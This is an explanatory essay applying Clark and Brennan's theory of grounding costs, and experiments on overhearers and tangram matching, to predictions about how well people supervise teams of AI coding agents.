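# Grounding costs and how well people monitor teams of AI agents

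## What is grounding, and what does it cost?

Grounding is the work people in a conversation do to establish that they have understood each other. Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford University, developed the idea with several colleagues in the 1980s by closely studying how people talk. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) extended it to telephones, email and other media. They argued that the costs of grounding, meaning the time and effort people spend on the small acts that check their understanding, depend on the medium. A nod takes almost no effort face to face, while an "okay" sent by keyboard has to be typed and may interrupt whatever the other person is writing.

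Some people now chat by text with several AI systems at once and have to keep track of what those systems are doing. An *agent* is an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal, for example by editing files and running tests until a program works. An *agent team* is several agents that work on one task and exchange messages with each other, the user, or both. *Monitoring* means following what agents do to notice when something needs a person's attention. *Oversight quality* means how accurately a person predicts what the agents will do, detects their errors, redirects them and judges how certain to be.

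The costs that Clark and Brennan described for human partners may also predict how well a person monitors a team of AI agents. One reason to investigate this is that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat understanding as a precondition for effective oversight, which they measure by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a stop button is of little use to an overseer who cannot recognise that something needs action.

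### How people establish that they have understood

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and believe they share. So if Ann and Bob have each heard that a meeting has moved, but neither knows that the other has heard, the new time is not yet common ground.

*Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) argues that speakers can utter the right sentence and still fail to add to common ground, even when nothing visibly goes wrong. Many theories of discourse had assumed otherwise, which Clark and Schaefer thought far too optimistic. Suppose Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may think she means Diane, or that Connie is leaving her husband. If neither of them notices the misunderstanding, their beliefs diverge further with each new sentence.

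Clark and Brennan take an example from a collection of recorded British conversations. Alan asks Barbara, with some stumbling, "do you and your husband have a car". Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara answers "no". Clark and Brennan say that Alan had only uttered some words in his first turn, because Barbara had not yet understood them. In their view, he succeeded in asking his question once they could both believe that she had understood, whereas on the usual account he asked it in the first turn.

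They call the whole unit a contribution, and it has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance for the partner to consider. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of understanding that both treat as good enough. Barbara's "have a car?" and Alan's "yeah" both belong to the acceptance phase, which ends when she starts to answer and he doesn't object to her answer.

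During the acceptance phase a listener can be in any of four states, for all of the utterance or for part of it:

- State 0: the listener did not notice that the speaker said anything.
- State 1: the listener noticed, but did not hear the words correctly.
- State 2: the listener heard the words correctly, but did not understand what the speaker meant.
- State 3: the listener understood what the speaker meant.

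Barbara seems to have been in state 3 for most of Alan's question but in state 2 for the last phrase, so she asked only about that phrase. Someone who says "pardon?" is reporting state 1, and the speaker will normally repeat everything.

The grounding criterion is the level of mutual understanding that partners treat as sufficient for their current purpose, and it rises with the stakes. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, because one wrong digit would make the call useless. Guests making small talk at a party check their understanding far less. Partners can also set different criteria. For example, a father teaching a game to a five-year-old may keep testing the child's understanding long after the child feels ready to play.

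What counts as evidence? One might expect speakers to watch only for complaints and otherwise assume that all is well. Clark and Brennan hold that people look for positive evidence too, and they describe three common forms:

- Acknowledgements, such as "uh huh" or a nod.
- The relevant next turn. A fitting answer shows that the listener understood the question, and an unfitting one exposes the failure, as when Chico Marx hears "Where can I get a hold of you?" and replies that he is ticklish.
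- Continued attention. A listener who keeps looking and listening in the expected way gives the speaker reason to carry on, and a puzzled look or a turned head takes that reason away.

Clark and Schaefer add two stronger forms of evidence, paraphrase and word-for-word repetition. They also explain why acknowledgements don't go on forever, even though an "uh huh" is itself an utterance and would seem to need its own "uh huh". They argue that people can accept each piece of evidence with a weaker one, so the chain soon ends in continued attention or the next turn. In practice it rarely takes more than two or three steps.

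All of this evidence can mislead. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, point out that listeners are under pressure to accept what they hear, because asking again takes extra turns, may offend the speaker and may make the listener look slow. So people sometimes feign understanding and hope to work out the meaning later. Two partners can also satisfy the grounding criterion while wrongly believing that they understand each other.

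### Least collaborative effort

Speech is full of false starts, corrections and half-finished descriptions that the other person completes. An older idea in the study of language, the principle of least effort, doesn't fully explain this. Under that principle, speakers produce the shortest utterance that will let the listener understand, so conversation would consist of brief, well-formed sentences.

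Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed a different principle, least collaborative effort. Partners try to minimise their combined work from the start of a contribution until they mutually accept it. A speaker may therefore deliberately offer a rough description, because composing a perfect one would take longer than letting the listener help. Often the speaker has no alternative, because they have too little time to plan or don't know enough about what the listener will recognise. The principle also explains why speakers prefer to correct their own slips, because a correction by the listener usually takes extra turns.

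Their evidence came from an experiment with tangrams, abstract shapes made by rearranging seven simple pieces. Eight pairs of Stanford students took part. The partners sat on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 figures. One, the director, had the figures in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with the figures in a new order each time.

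Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth. Their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Overall, the pairs misplaced only 2% of figures. One director first described a figure as someone ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and ended up calling it "the ice skater". The simplest exchange, in which the director names the figure and the matcher says something like "okay", accounted for 18% of placements on the first trial and 84% on the last.

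The shrinking number of figures left to choose from can partly explain why directors used fewer words as a trial went on. The last of the 12 figures hardly needs describing, since it is the only one left, and on the first trial directors used about 4.6 fewer words with each position. But the number of remaining figures shrinks in the same way on every trial, so if this were the only reason, the saving per position would have stayed the same. It dropped to 1.0 word on the second trial and 0.4 on the sixth. By then the pairs had agreed on names, which worked however many figures were left.

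The experiment cannot separate the effect of collaboration from that of practice at describing the shapes, because every matcher could talk back. To separate the two, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs rely on earlier work by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, who found that people shorten their repeated descriptions less when they speak into a tape recorder.

The tangram result also shows why it helps to distinguish *grounding cost* from *grounding effort*. Grounding cost is how much time and work a particular way of grounding requires in a given medium. Grounding effort is the time and work that people actually put in. The medium stayed the same from the first trial to the sixth, so the cost of a word or a turn did not change, but effort fell because the pairs had built up common ground. Effort can also stay about the same when costs change, because people may switch to another technique if a medium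 makes one harder to use.

### Eight constraints and eleven costs

Clark and Brennan describe media by eight properties, which they call constraints, although each is something a medium makes possible. A medium constrains its users when it lacks one of these properties.

- Copresence: the partners share a physical environment.
- Visibility: they can see each other.
- Audibility: they communicate by speaking.
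- Cotemporality: one partner receives a message at roughly the time the other produces it.
- Simultaneity: both can send and receive at once.
- Sequentiality: their turns cannot get out of order.
- Reviewability: the partner can go back over earlier messages.
- Revisability: the sender can privately change a message before sending it.

When a medium lacks one of these, some grounding techniques become harder or impossible, so people use others. Clark and Brennan list eleven costs that change with the medium.

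| Cost | Who pays | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Speaker | Planning and rewording an utterance |
| Production | Speaker | Speaking, typing or writing it |
| Reception | Addressee | Listening or reading, and waiting while the other person composes |
| Understanding | Addressee | Working out the meaning, which is harder when context is missing |
| Start-up | Both | Getting the partner to notice a new message and accept being addressed |
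| Delay | Both | Pausing to plan or revise while the partner waits, and perhaps misreads the pause |
| Asynchrony | Both | Losing precise timing, so that an "okay" no longer attaches to one phrase |
| Speaker change | Both | Passing the turn from one person to another |
| Display | Both | Pointing, nodding or showing an object |
| Fault | Both | The consequences of a mistake, from misunderstanding to embarrassment |
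| Repair | Both | Correcting the mistake |

These costs trade off against each other. A letter writer can spend an hour on one paragraph because the reader does not notice the delay, and the careful wording reduces faults and repairs. On the telephone a long silence is awkward, so people speak sooner and fix mistakes as they go.

As evidence, Clark and Brennan cite a 1984 study by Philip Cohen in which tutors told students how to assemble a pump. Over the telephone, tutors first got the student to identify a part, then said what to do with it. Over a keyboard, they put both steps in one message. That fits the theory, because changing speakers takes much more effort on a keyboard than on the telephone, so typists try to do more in each turn. But Clark and Brennan were explaining a result that Cohen already had. They also expected more misunderstandings over the keyboard, but supported this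 with an argument and no error counts. The eleven costs are a well-motivated list of places to look for trouble, but they have no units, so nobody can add them up to show that one medium's costs are 20% higher than another's.

*The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) applies the account to a computer as a partner. In its example, a man types a command to copy a report into a folder called "public", then does the same with a budget. Each time, the computer returns only a prompt. He later discovers that no such folder existed. The computer had created a file called "public" and then overwritten the report with the budget. Users learn from such accidents to list the folder's contents after every copy. In the 1991 scheme, both partners bear fault and repair costs, but a computer that gives poor feedback leaves the extra work to the user.

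### Placing a team of agents in the scheme

For example, an experimental feature of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, lets a user run a team of agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead agent that assigns work to teammates. Each teammate works separately, messages the others and takes tasks from a shared list. The user can talk to the lead, or open any teammate's transcript to read it, send a message or interrupt.

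Clark and Brennan classified seven media by their constraints. The last two rows of the table below are additions that apply their 1991 definitions to text chat with agents.

| Medium | Properties it offers |
|---|---|
| Face to face | Copresence, visibility, audibility, cotemporality, simultaneity, sequentiality |
| Video conference | Visibility, audibility, cotemporality, simultaneity, sequentiality |
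| Telephone | Audibility, cotemporality, simultaneity, sequentiality |
| Keyboard conference | Cotemporality, sequentiality, reviewability |
| Answering machine | Audibility, reviewability |
| Email and letters | Reviewability, revisability |
| Text chat with one agent | Cotemporality, sequentiality, reviewability, revisability |
| Text chat with an agent team | Cotemporality in the open transcript only, reviewability, revisability |

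A chat with one agent resembles a 1991 keyboard conference, except that the user can edit a message before sending it. *A Context Alignment Pre-processor for Enhancing the Coherence of Human-LLM Dialog* (2026) infers from Clark and Brennan's account, without measuring it, that text-based interaction with computers has much higher grounding costs than face-to-face talk. Adding teammates makes the chat more like email, because the other transcripts grow while the user reads one, and turns no longer form a single sequence. Claude Code can also show every teammate in its own pane, which restores cotemporality on the screen, but a person can still read only one pane at a time.

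Suppose a user has asked a team to rewrite a website's login system, and a teammate reports that it has moved the password check "as agreed". The user has to work out which teammate wrote this, which check it means and who agreed. Perhaps two teammates agreed on this in messages that the user never opened. Reception and understanding costs are therefore higher than with a single agent. Clark and Brennan expected higher reception costs in any group, since a reader has to identify who is writing. The user is also only an overhearer of messages between teammates, someone who follows a conversation without taking part in it, and so cannot assume that the writer worded them for an outsider.

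Start-up and speaker change costs rise a little because the user needs a few keystrokes to switch to another agent and then has to recall what that agent was doing. Asynchrony costs rise because a reply may arrive after the agent has moved on to something else. Display costs change less because even with one agent, the user has to name a file or paste a line of code where a colleague at the same desk would point.

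Fault and repair costs probably rise the most. Clark and Brennan say that both are higher in a group. In a team of agents, if the lead misreads the request, it may assign every teammate a task based on that mistake. The user then has to correct the lead, find out which teammates have acted on the mistake, and have them undo the work.

Some grounding costs go down. The user can give one instruction to the lead agent and leave it to brief the others, which lowers formulation and production costs compared with instructing each agent separately. Delay costs are low in the conversational sense because no agent takes offence at a slow reply, but a team that keeps working while the user thinks may get further into a mistake. The written record also makes it easy to go back to an earlier message, if the user knows which one to look for.

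Clark and Brennan note that silence in email is ambiguous because the sender cannot tell which of the four states the other person is in. An idle teammate is similarly ambiguous, since it may have done what the user meant or finished a task it misunderstood. An explicit approval can also mislead. According to Anthropic, a teammate can be required to send the lead a plan before it changes anything, but Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. A user who sees that approval in the record could easily mistake it for acceptance in Clark and Schaefer's sense, though no one has yet given any evidence of having understood the plan.

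## What does the theory predict about monitoring a team of agents?

Clark and Brennan predicted that when people communicate, they choose, from the grounding techniques a medium allows, the ones that take the least combined effort. Their prediction doesn't cover how well people supervise, do the task or notice each other's mistakes.

Getting from there to monitoring takes three more steps:

1. When grounding costs more, a supervisor with limited time ends up with less common ground.
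2. With less common ground, the supervisor predicts the agents less accurately and notices fewer surprises.
3. A supervisor who notices less also corrects less, or corrects too late.

Clark and Brennan did not argue for any of these. Support for the last two comes mainly from research on how people work with each other and with automated systems.

### From conversation to teamwork

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extended Clark's account of conversation to teams, including teams with automated members. In a joint activity, as the paper defines it, the parties intend to work together and each one's actions depend on the others'. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet, because neither's playing depends on the other's. A supervisor who can redirect agents may therefore be in a joint activity with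 them, but a person who can only watch them is not.

A companion article, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, lists four requirements for joint activity:

- Agreement: the participants commit themselves, often without saying so, to work together, to repair misunderstandings and to tell the others if they drop out.
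- Mutual predictability: each can anticipate what the others will do well enough to plan their own actions.
- Mutual directability: each can change what the others are doing when conditions or priorities change.
- Common ground: the participants maintain it throughout and watch for signs that they are losing it.

Klein and colleagues describe common ground as perhaps the most important basis for predicting what others will do. For example, when one relay runner calls "stick", the next knows the baton is coming and reaches back for it. Similarly, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) say in *How to make automated systems team players* that users need to see what automated agents are doing and will do next, and to be able to redirect them.

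A flight simulation that Klein and colleagues describe shows how a failure can pass through all of these steps. A pilot enters altitude limits for landing on one runway, and air traffic control then switches the flight to another. The pilot enters the new runway and assumes that the limits still apply, but the automation deletes them. The only sign is that two indications disappear from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened. Of the 14 who did, 12 still could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits. In their account, the study had no comparison group with a clearer display, so it doesn't show how many pilots one would have helped.

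Klein and colleagues also describe what they call the fundamental common ground breakdown. Suppose a user believes that an agent knows the old login page must stay online. The agent lacks this information, so it doesn't ask about the page. The user takes its silence as a sign that all is well, and explains away the first odd results. The user is now both wrong and confident, so oversight quality has to include how well people's confidence matches their accuracy.

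Applying these ideas to agents calls for caution. Klein and colleagues warn that conversation is a limited model for teamwork because it leaves out following a plan and taking direction from a leader. Supervising agents involves a lot of both. They developed their account from relay races, driving and football coaching, and illustrated it with incidents, so it is better evidence that these breakdowns happen than of how often they do. They also wrote in 2004 that no automation that existed or was expected at the time could fully enter into the kind of agreement people make. Agents can now explain a plan in ordinary language, but a supervisor still has to check whether they follow it.

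### Four predictions

Combined with the costs in Clark and Brennan's list, the requirements for joint activity lead to four predictions that experiments can test.

1. **More agents mean more grounding effort and worse prediction of the team.** Messages from a group cost more to read, and Klein and colleagues note that the work of coordinating a conversation also grows with the number of participants. If the supervisor has no extra time, they should understand each agent less well and find it harder to say what the team will do next. But clear roles could have the opposite effect. If one agent only writes tests and another only reviews code, the pair may be easier to predict than a single agent that does both. The prediction fails if people can follow a team with no more effort than one agent doing the same job, or predict it just as well.

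2. **A supervisor who only reads the agents' exchange understands it less well than a participant.** Such a reader is an overhearer, so nobody rewords a message to make sure that they have understood it. Fox Tree and Clark (2013), citing earlier research, link the ability to give a speaker immediate feedback with better understanding. A fair test would give the reader and the participant the same words. The size of the disadvantage should also depend on the purpose. Klein and colleagues describe flight controllers at Johnson Space Center who listened to a colleague's voice channel to judge whether they could interrupt. Listening in was good enough for that, although it might not be for finding a flaw in the colleague's reasoning.

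3. **Making agents' work cheaper to understand raises error detection.** A supervisor who spends less time working out what each message means can read more of them, or check whether they are right. However, people who already understand enough for their purpose may simply stop earlier. A supervisor can also understand a clear explanation of a wrong calculation without noticing the error, because understanding is different from verification. The prediction is therefore most plausible for errors that become obvious once the message is clear, such as an agent editing the wrong file.

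4. **Letting the supervisor question the agents costs effort but improves judgement.** A question turns a reader into a participant, who can ask for exactly what is missing. Klein and colleagues warn that teams which save effort by signalling less are more likely to break down. On the other hand, the answer may be false, and a supervisor who believes it may become more confident and less accurate. People may also not use the option. Davies (2006), in *Testing Dialogue Principles in Task-Oriented Dialogues*, argues that speakers save their own effort, even at the expense of the pair. If so, some supervisors will leave a question unasked even when the answer would save the whole team time. An experiment therefore has to record whether people actually ask.

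### Cost and effort can move separately

Suppose a supervisor has 30 minutes to read 60 messages from a team of agents, and keeps reading until the time or the messages run out. Better-written messages take less time to understand.

| Time needed per message | Messages understood | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 | 30 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 60 | 30 minutes |
| 15 seconds | 60 | 15 minutes |

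Halving the time needed per message from one minute to 30 seconds doubles the number of messages the supervisor understands, but the supervisor still spends 30 minutes reading. Researchers who recorded only reading time would wrongly conclude that the better messages made no difference. Reading time falls only when each message takes less than 30 seconds, because the supervisor can then understand all 60 messages with time to spare. In general, if each message takes *c* minutes, the supervisor understands 30/*c* messages, up to a maximum of 60, and spends 60*c* minutes, up to a maximum of 30.

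The same amount of effort can therefore have different causes. A supervisor who spends half an hour on a few messages may be struggling with unclear writing, or may be checking clear writing carefully because a mistake would have serious consequences. A supervisor who spends very little time reading may have understood quickly or given up.

Mills describes an experiment on typed dialogue in which extra effort seems to have been a sign of trouble but may also have improved understanding. When someone revised a message before sending it, the server turned the private revision into a visible correction, such as "On the top square umm I meant row." People who received these corrections did worse at the task, but they also used more abstract and systematic descriptions. The proposed explanation is that the corrections made people work harder to sort out what they meant, which gave them a better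 shared way of describing positions.

Davies looked for a general relationship between effort and success in the Map Task, a collection of recorded dialogues in which one person describes a route on their map and the other draws it on a map with some different landmarks. Davies tried eight measures of effort. Four were based on the number of turns and words, and four on a coding scheme for how much work the speakers put into what they said. None was significantly related to how accurately the pair reproduced the route.

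People who left out more useful steps, such as asking whether the partner's map had a landmark before giving directions past it, tended to make more errors. The average number of these omissions had a rank correlation of 0.57 with errors, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Omissions were also more common in the parts of the dialogue where the route went wrong. When people gave directions for a map a second time, they left out fewer checks and made fewer errors, although their total effort did not fall significantly. They seem to have used about the same effort on more useful steps. For monitoring agents, this suggests recording whether the supervisor checked the steps that mattered, as well as how long they spent.

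Davies also reports an experiment by Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs in which pairs worked out a route through a city. Some people had to know the route well enough to describe it to a driver, while others only had to estimate the travel time. Pairs who both had the demanding goal talked longer than pairs who both had the easy one, but later reproduced the route no more accurately. Mixed pairs did worst, especially the people in them with the demanding goal. A careful supervisor may have a similar problem with agents that report only enough for a casual reader, though the experiment involved only people.

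### How to measure cost, effort and oversight quality

Asking whether a team is "difficult" to work with would mix these things together. In *Different but Equal*, Pinhanez, Candello and colleagues (2018) considered difficulty too ill-defined to study, so their chatbot experiment had separate questions about the outcome and about whether users could predict the agents, direct them and manage common ground. A study of monitoring could use the following measures.

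| Quantity | Possible measure | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding cost | Time a separate group of readers needs to answer a question about one message correctly | Readers who know the subject are faster |
| Grounding effort | Time spent reading, waiting, asking and clarifying | Long times can mean confusion or care |
| Prediction | Pause the team, ask what each agent will do next, and compare the answer with what happens | Repetitive agents are easy to predict |
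| Error detection | Plant known errors and count how many people find, along with false alarms | Someone who flags everything finds every error |
| Redirection | Time from noticing a problem until the agents are back on course | Some mistakes are harder to undo |
| Certainty | Compare stated confidence with the share of correct judgements | Easy questions can hide overconfidence |

For example, a supervisor who is 90% sure of each of 20 judgements should get about 18 right. If they get only 12 right, they are overconfident, even if everyone else got fewer right.

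Effort is the hardest of these to count. Davies, in *Least collaborative effort or least individual effort*, notes that a longer utterance does not necessarily take more effort. A short, precise question to an agent may take longer to compose than a rambling one. *There is a power law of joint communicative effort* reports that researchers have mostly measured one person's effort in a single channel, and it combines both partners' effort across speech and gesture. A supervisor's effort also includes more than reading messages. Brennan treats looking up the result of a command as a way of grounding with a computer, because the result shows how the computer interpreted the command. Opening a file to see how an agent interpreted a request would also count as grounding, although the supervisor may be verifying the work at the same time.

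### Is the explanation circular?

A sceptic could object that the theory infers costs from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If someone concludes that acknowledgements are costly in a chat program because people send few of them, and then uses that cost to explain why people send so few, no result could prove the explanation wrong.

Traum's *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* compares how often people grounded what others said in two settings. In a set of spoken dialogues, more than 93% of substantive turns drew a response that helped to ground them. In a virtual world where people typed messages and shared a whiteboard, 41% of communications did. Traum attributes some of the difference to how much people needed to ground, but gives more weight to the costs and possibilities of each medium. This is plausible, because a whiteboard stays visible and may need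 less confirmation. But the groups also did different tasks, and the comparison doesn't measure cost separately.

Davies makes a similar criticism of the idea that partners minimise their combined effort. Experiments show that partners change how they divide the work, but there is "no concrete way of measuring" whether the total falls. If people do more work than expected, a defender of the theory can also appeal to the grounding criterion and say that those people wanted to understand each other better. In the Map Task, speakers took fewer risks the second time, and Davies thinks it makes little sense to attribute this to a change in their criterion partway through.

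One reply is to specify the costs in a model before looking at the behaviour. David Traum, a computer scientist who builds dialogue systems, developed two models that help with this. His grounding acts model tracks what partners have grounded so far. Suppose one person says "Move the boxcar to Corning" and then "and load it with oranges", and the partner replies "ok". In Clark and Schaefer's account, nobody can tell after the first line whether the presentation is complete. Traum instead gives each utterance one of seven functions: starting a unit, continuing it, acknowledging it, repairing it, requesting a repair, requesting an acknowledgement or cancelling it. After the first line, the model records a unit that still needs an acknowledgement. The second line continues the unit, and "ok" grounds it. If the partner had asked "where?", the model would have recorded that the speaker still had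 to make a repair.

Before looking at what the supervisor did, a researcher could use this model to list which of an agent's messages still need a response. However, the model treats material as either grounded or not, and Traum designed it for two participants. The low rate of acknowledgement in the virtual world also suggests that not every unanswered message is a failure.

Traum's second model deals with costs directly. It estimates how useful an action would be for grounding a piece of information:

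usefulness = importance × (understanding after − understanding before) / cost

"Understanding" here means what Traum calls groundedness, or how well the partners have grounded the information. The cost includes the effort of taking the action and interpreting it, any repairs that follow, and what the person could have been doing instead. Understanding beyond what the purpose requires adds no benefit.

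For example, suppose a supervisor's understanding of an agent's message is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rereading the discussion would raise it to 0.6 and take 4 minutes, a gain of 0.05 per minute. Asking the agent would raise it to 0.9 and take 5 minutes, including the wait, a gain of 0.1 per minute. The supervisor should therefore ask. If asking took more than 10 minutes, rereading would be better. Rereading would also be better if 0.6 were good enough, even if asking took only 5 minutes, because both options would provide the same useful gain and rereading is quicker.

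An experimenter could measure these gains and times with one group of people, then predict when a second group will switch from asking to rereading. If the second group kept asking despite 15-minute waits, the prediction would be wrong. The experimenter would also have to set the required level of understanding beforehand, for instance by telling people the consequences of a mistake. Otherwise they could explain away a failed prediction by changing that level afterwards.

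Traum calls the formula an initial attempt and says that none of the existing scales for degrees of grounding is fully satisfactory, so the numbers in the example would be hard to measure. He also notes that mutual belief is very hard to test, because people may behave the same way when only one of them has understood. This is less of a problem for monitoring, because a supervisor's prediction of what an agent will do next can be checked against what the agent does, whatever the agent has registered about the supervisor's understanding.

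## Does someone who only watches a conversation understand it as well as a participant?

Experiments on human conversation mostly support the second prediction. A listener who hears every word but cannot speak tends to understand less than the person the speaker is addressing.

The best-known evidence is a 1989 experiment by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark. They used the tangram task, in which a director describes abstract figures so that a matcher can put them in order. Overhearers listened to the same conversations and tried to put the same figures in order. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, which Brennan co-wrote, report these results:

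| Listener | Could talk to the director? | Figures placed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher | Yes | Nearly all |
| Overhearer from round 1 | No | About 80% in round 1, about 90% by round 4 |
| Overhearer from round 3 | No | 68–73% |

Missing part of the conversation does not explain all of the overhearers' errors. Those who listened from the first round heard exactly the same words as the matcher, so comparing the two is a fair test of the prediction. These overhearers improved with practice but were still getting about one figure in ten wrong by round 4. The pace of the conversation was not the whole problem either, because the late overhearers did worst even when they could stop and start the recording.

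The late overhearers lacked information because the pair had agreed on short names for the figures by round 3. They seem to have lost roughly 20 percentage points by missing the first two rounds, on top of the 10 or so that early overhearers lost by not taking part. Even when everyone hears the same words, their motivation could differ, since an overhearer may try less hard because nobody is depending on them.

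### Why the clarification stops too soon

Schober and Clark's explanation is that matchers, unlike overhearers, can ground what they hear with the director. The director and matcher move on once they reach what Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion, whether or not an overhearer has understood.

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, give an example from earlier recordings. A director says that a figure looks like someone trying to climb stairs, with one foot way above the other. The matcher asks whether there is a slanted diamond on the right side, hears that there is, and says "Got it", and they go on to the next figure. The diamond was enough for this matcher to identify the figure, but an overhearer might have been unsure about the feet and would have heard nothing more about them.

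By the sixth trial, the director said only "stair climber" and the matcher said "Okay". A late overhearer who hears just that exchange has to guess which of 12 abstract shapes looks most like a stair climber. As a pair builds common ground, they say less, so a newcomer gets less information.

According to Wang and colleagues, some overhearers recognise a figure before the matcher does and have to wait, while others recognise it after the pair has moved on and fall behind. A matcher can avoid both problems by saying "got it" sooner or asking for more time.

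### What is it worth to have heard an earlier conversation?

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark tested how different kinds of exposure to a conversation affect later work with the same speaker. In each group of three students, a director did the tangram task six times with one matcher and then six times with a second. There were 96 students, with eight groups in each of four conditions. The conditions differed in where the second matcher was during the first conversation:

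- A *side participant* sat silently about a metre from the director, saw the figures and heard everything.
- An *omniscient bystander* saw the director's figures and heard everything over a video link from the next room. The director knew this.
- A *simple bystander* sat further back in the same room and heard everything, but could not see the figures.
- A *naive partner* did an unrelated task in another room.

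The table compares the director's last trial with the first matcher to the director's first trial with the second matcher. "Familiar wording" is the share of figures that the director introduced as if the listener already knew the description, using phrases such as "the stair climber" instead of "someone climbing stairs".

| Second matcher | Last trial with first matcher | First trial with second matcher | Words per figure with second matcher | Familiar wording with second matcher |
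|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side participant | 44 seconds | 70 seconds | 15 | 86% |
| Omniscient bystander | 55 seconds | 128 seconds | 23 | 50% |
| Simple bystander | 50 seconds | 217 seconds | 46 | 18% |
| Naive partner | 48 seconds | 196 seconds | 30 | 10% |

Hearing the descriptions without seeing the figures did not help. Directors took about as long with these simple bystanders as with people who had heard nothing, and they used more words with the bystanders.

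The side participants and omniscient bystanders had the same information, but directors worked almost twice as fast with the side participants, partly because they assumed the side participants had followed the earlier conversation. They used familiar wording for the first figure with every side participant, before that person had shown any sign of having followed it. They were more cautious with someone who had watched from another room and might not have been paying attention. The comparison is imperfect because the omniscient bystanders' groups came from a different university, but all four sets of directors had been equally fast with their first matchers.

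These results also help separate the effect of collaboration from that of practice, which the original tangram experiment couldn't do. In the naive partner condition, directors used 41 words per figure on their first trial and 8 on their sixth. With a new partner, they used 30. If practice had been the main reason for the shorter descriptions, the word count should have stayed close to 8.

The bystanders could still come to understand fairly quickly once they were allowed to talk, though the first trial or two took longer. Only 2.3% of placements were wrong, and the error rate did not differ significantly between conditions. By the sixth trial with the second matcher, all four conditions took between 38 and 49 seconds.

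### When the speaker cannot check

An overhearer differs from an addressee in that the speaker isn't talking to them and they can't respond. An experiment in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004) helps separate these two differences. A director told a builder how to assemble ten models, each made of six to eight large Lego blocks. Some pairs could talk freely. Other directors recorded their instructions for a builder to follow later. Those builders were the intended audience but couldn't ask questions.

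People who built the block models from a director's taped instructions got 39% of them wrong, even though they could pause and rewind the tape as often as they liked. Pairs who could talk, but whose director could not see the blocks, got 5% wrong. Those working from the tape also took about a third longer per model, even without counting the director's recording time.

The instructions seem to have caused most of the errors. Clark and Krych gave the worst recording to a second builder, who got nine of the ten models wrong, compared with all ten for the first. Replaying a bad explanation doesn't supply the missing information, and these directors had no way to find out what they were leaving out.

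Clark and Krych also compared pairs who could talk while the director either could or could not see the builder's workspace.

| | Director sees the blocks | Director cannot see the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Time per model | 90 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Words per model, both partners | 213 | 450 |
| Models with an error | 5 of 140 | 7 of 140 |

When directors could see the blocks, builders often asked a question without speaking, by holding a block just above where they thought it belonged. Directors confirmed or corrected them, sometimes partway through a sentence. In one model that Clark and Krych analysed closely, pairs spent 5% of their time checking that a block was in the right place, compared with 21% when the blocks were hidden. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference.

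So when checking was harder, pairs put in more effort and made about as few errors as when it was easier. Errors rose sharply when checking became impossible. These pairs could take as long as they needed, but the first step from grounding costs to poor monitoring assumes that the supervisor has limited time. A supervisor with a deadline may not be able to stay accurate by putting in more effort.

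Clark and Krych point out that novelists and newspaper reporters get no immediate feedback either, yet readers seem to understand them. These writers have learned to anticipate misunderstandings and revise. Clark and Krych's experiment is therefore better evidence about spontaneous speech than about carefully written text.

### When outsiders do better

Overhearers learn from the listener as well as the speaker. In 1999, Jean Fox Tree found that people who overheard a dialogue identified tangrams more accurately than people who overheard a monologue. *Interaction in dialogue* (Catchpole, 2006) replicated the finding. One of Fox Tree's proposed explanations is that a dialogue may offer more than one way of seeing a figure. If one partner calls it a chicken and the other an ice skater, an overhearer who can't see the chicken may still see the skater. Another is that dialogues contain more words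 such as "oh", which may help an overhearer follow how the conversation is developing.

*Addressee Backchannels Influence Overhearers' Comprehension of Dialogue* (Tolins and Fox Tree, 2014) tested whether overhearers pay attention to these small responses. Tolins and Fox Tree edited recordings of people talking about bad roommates so that different students heard "really", "uh huh" or a pause at the same point. After responses like "really" or "oh", students took about 1.2 seconds to recognise a word in what the speaker said next, compared with just over a second after "uh huh" or a pause. A second experiment, which tested words from before the response, suggested that the delay wasn't only due to distraction. Students recognised those words faster after a "really" if the speaker then went on with the story, and more slowly if the speaker elaborated on the same point. Tolins and Fox Tree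 conclude that overhearers use such responses to anticipate what the speaker will do. Their experiments measured reaction times, so they don't show how much this improves understanding.

Outsiders may also be better at noticing that a conversation is going wrong. Tolins and Fox Tree cite a 1993 study by Bly in which overhearers detected evasive answers that addressees missed. They suggest that addressees miss such answers because they are invested in making sense of the conversation together with the speaker.

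Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to say ambiguous sentences while trying to convey one particular meaning. Speakers consistently overestimated how often their addressees understood them. Overhearers who knew the intended meaning did not systematically overestimate, which suggests that knowing the meaning is not enough to cause the bias. The overhearers' individual guesses may still have been inaccurate, since errors in both directions can cancel out.

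### From overhearing people to reading agents' messages

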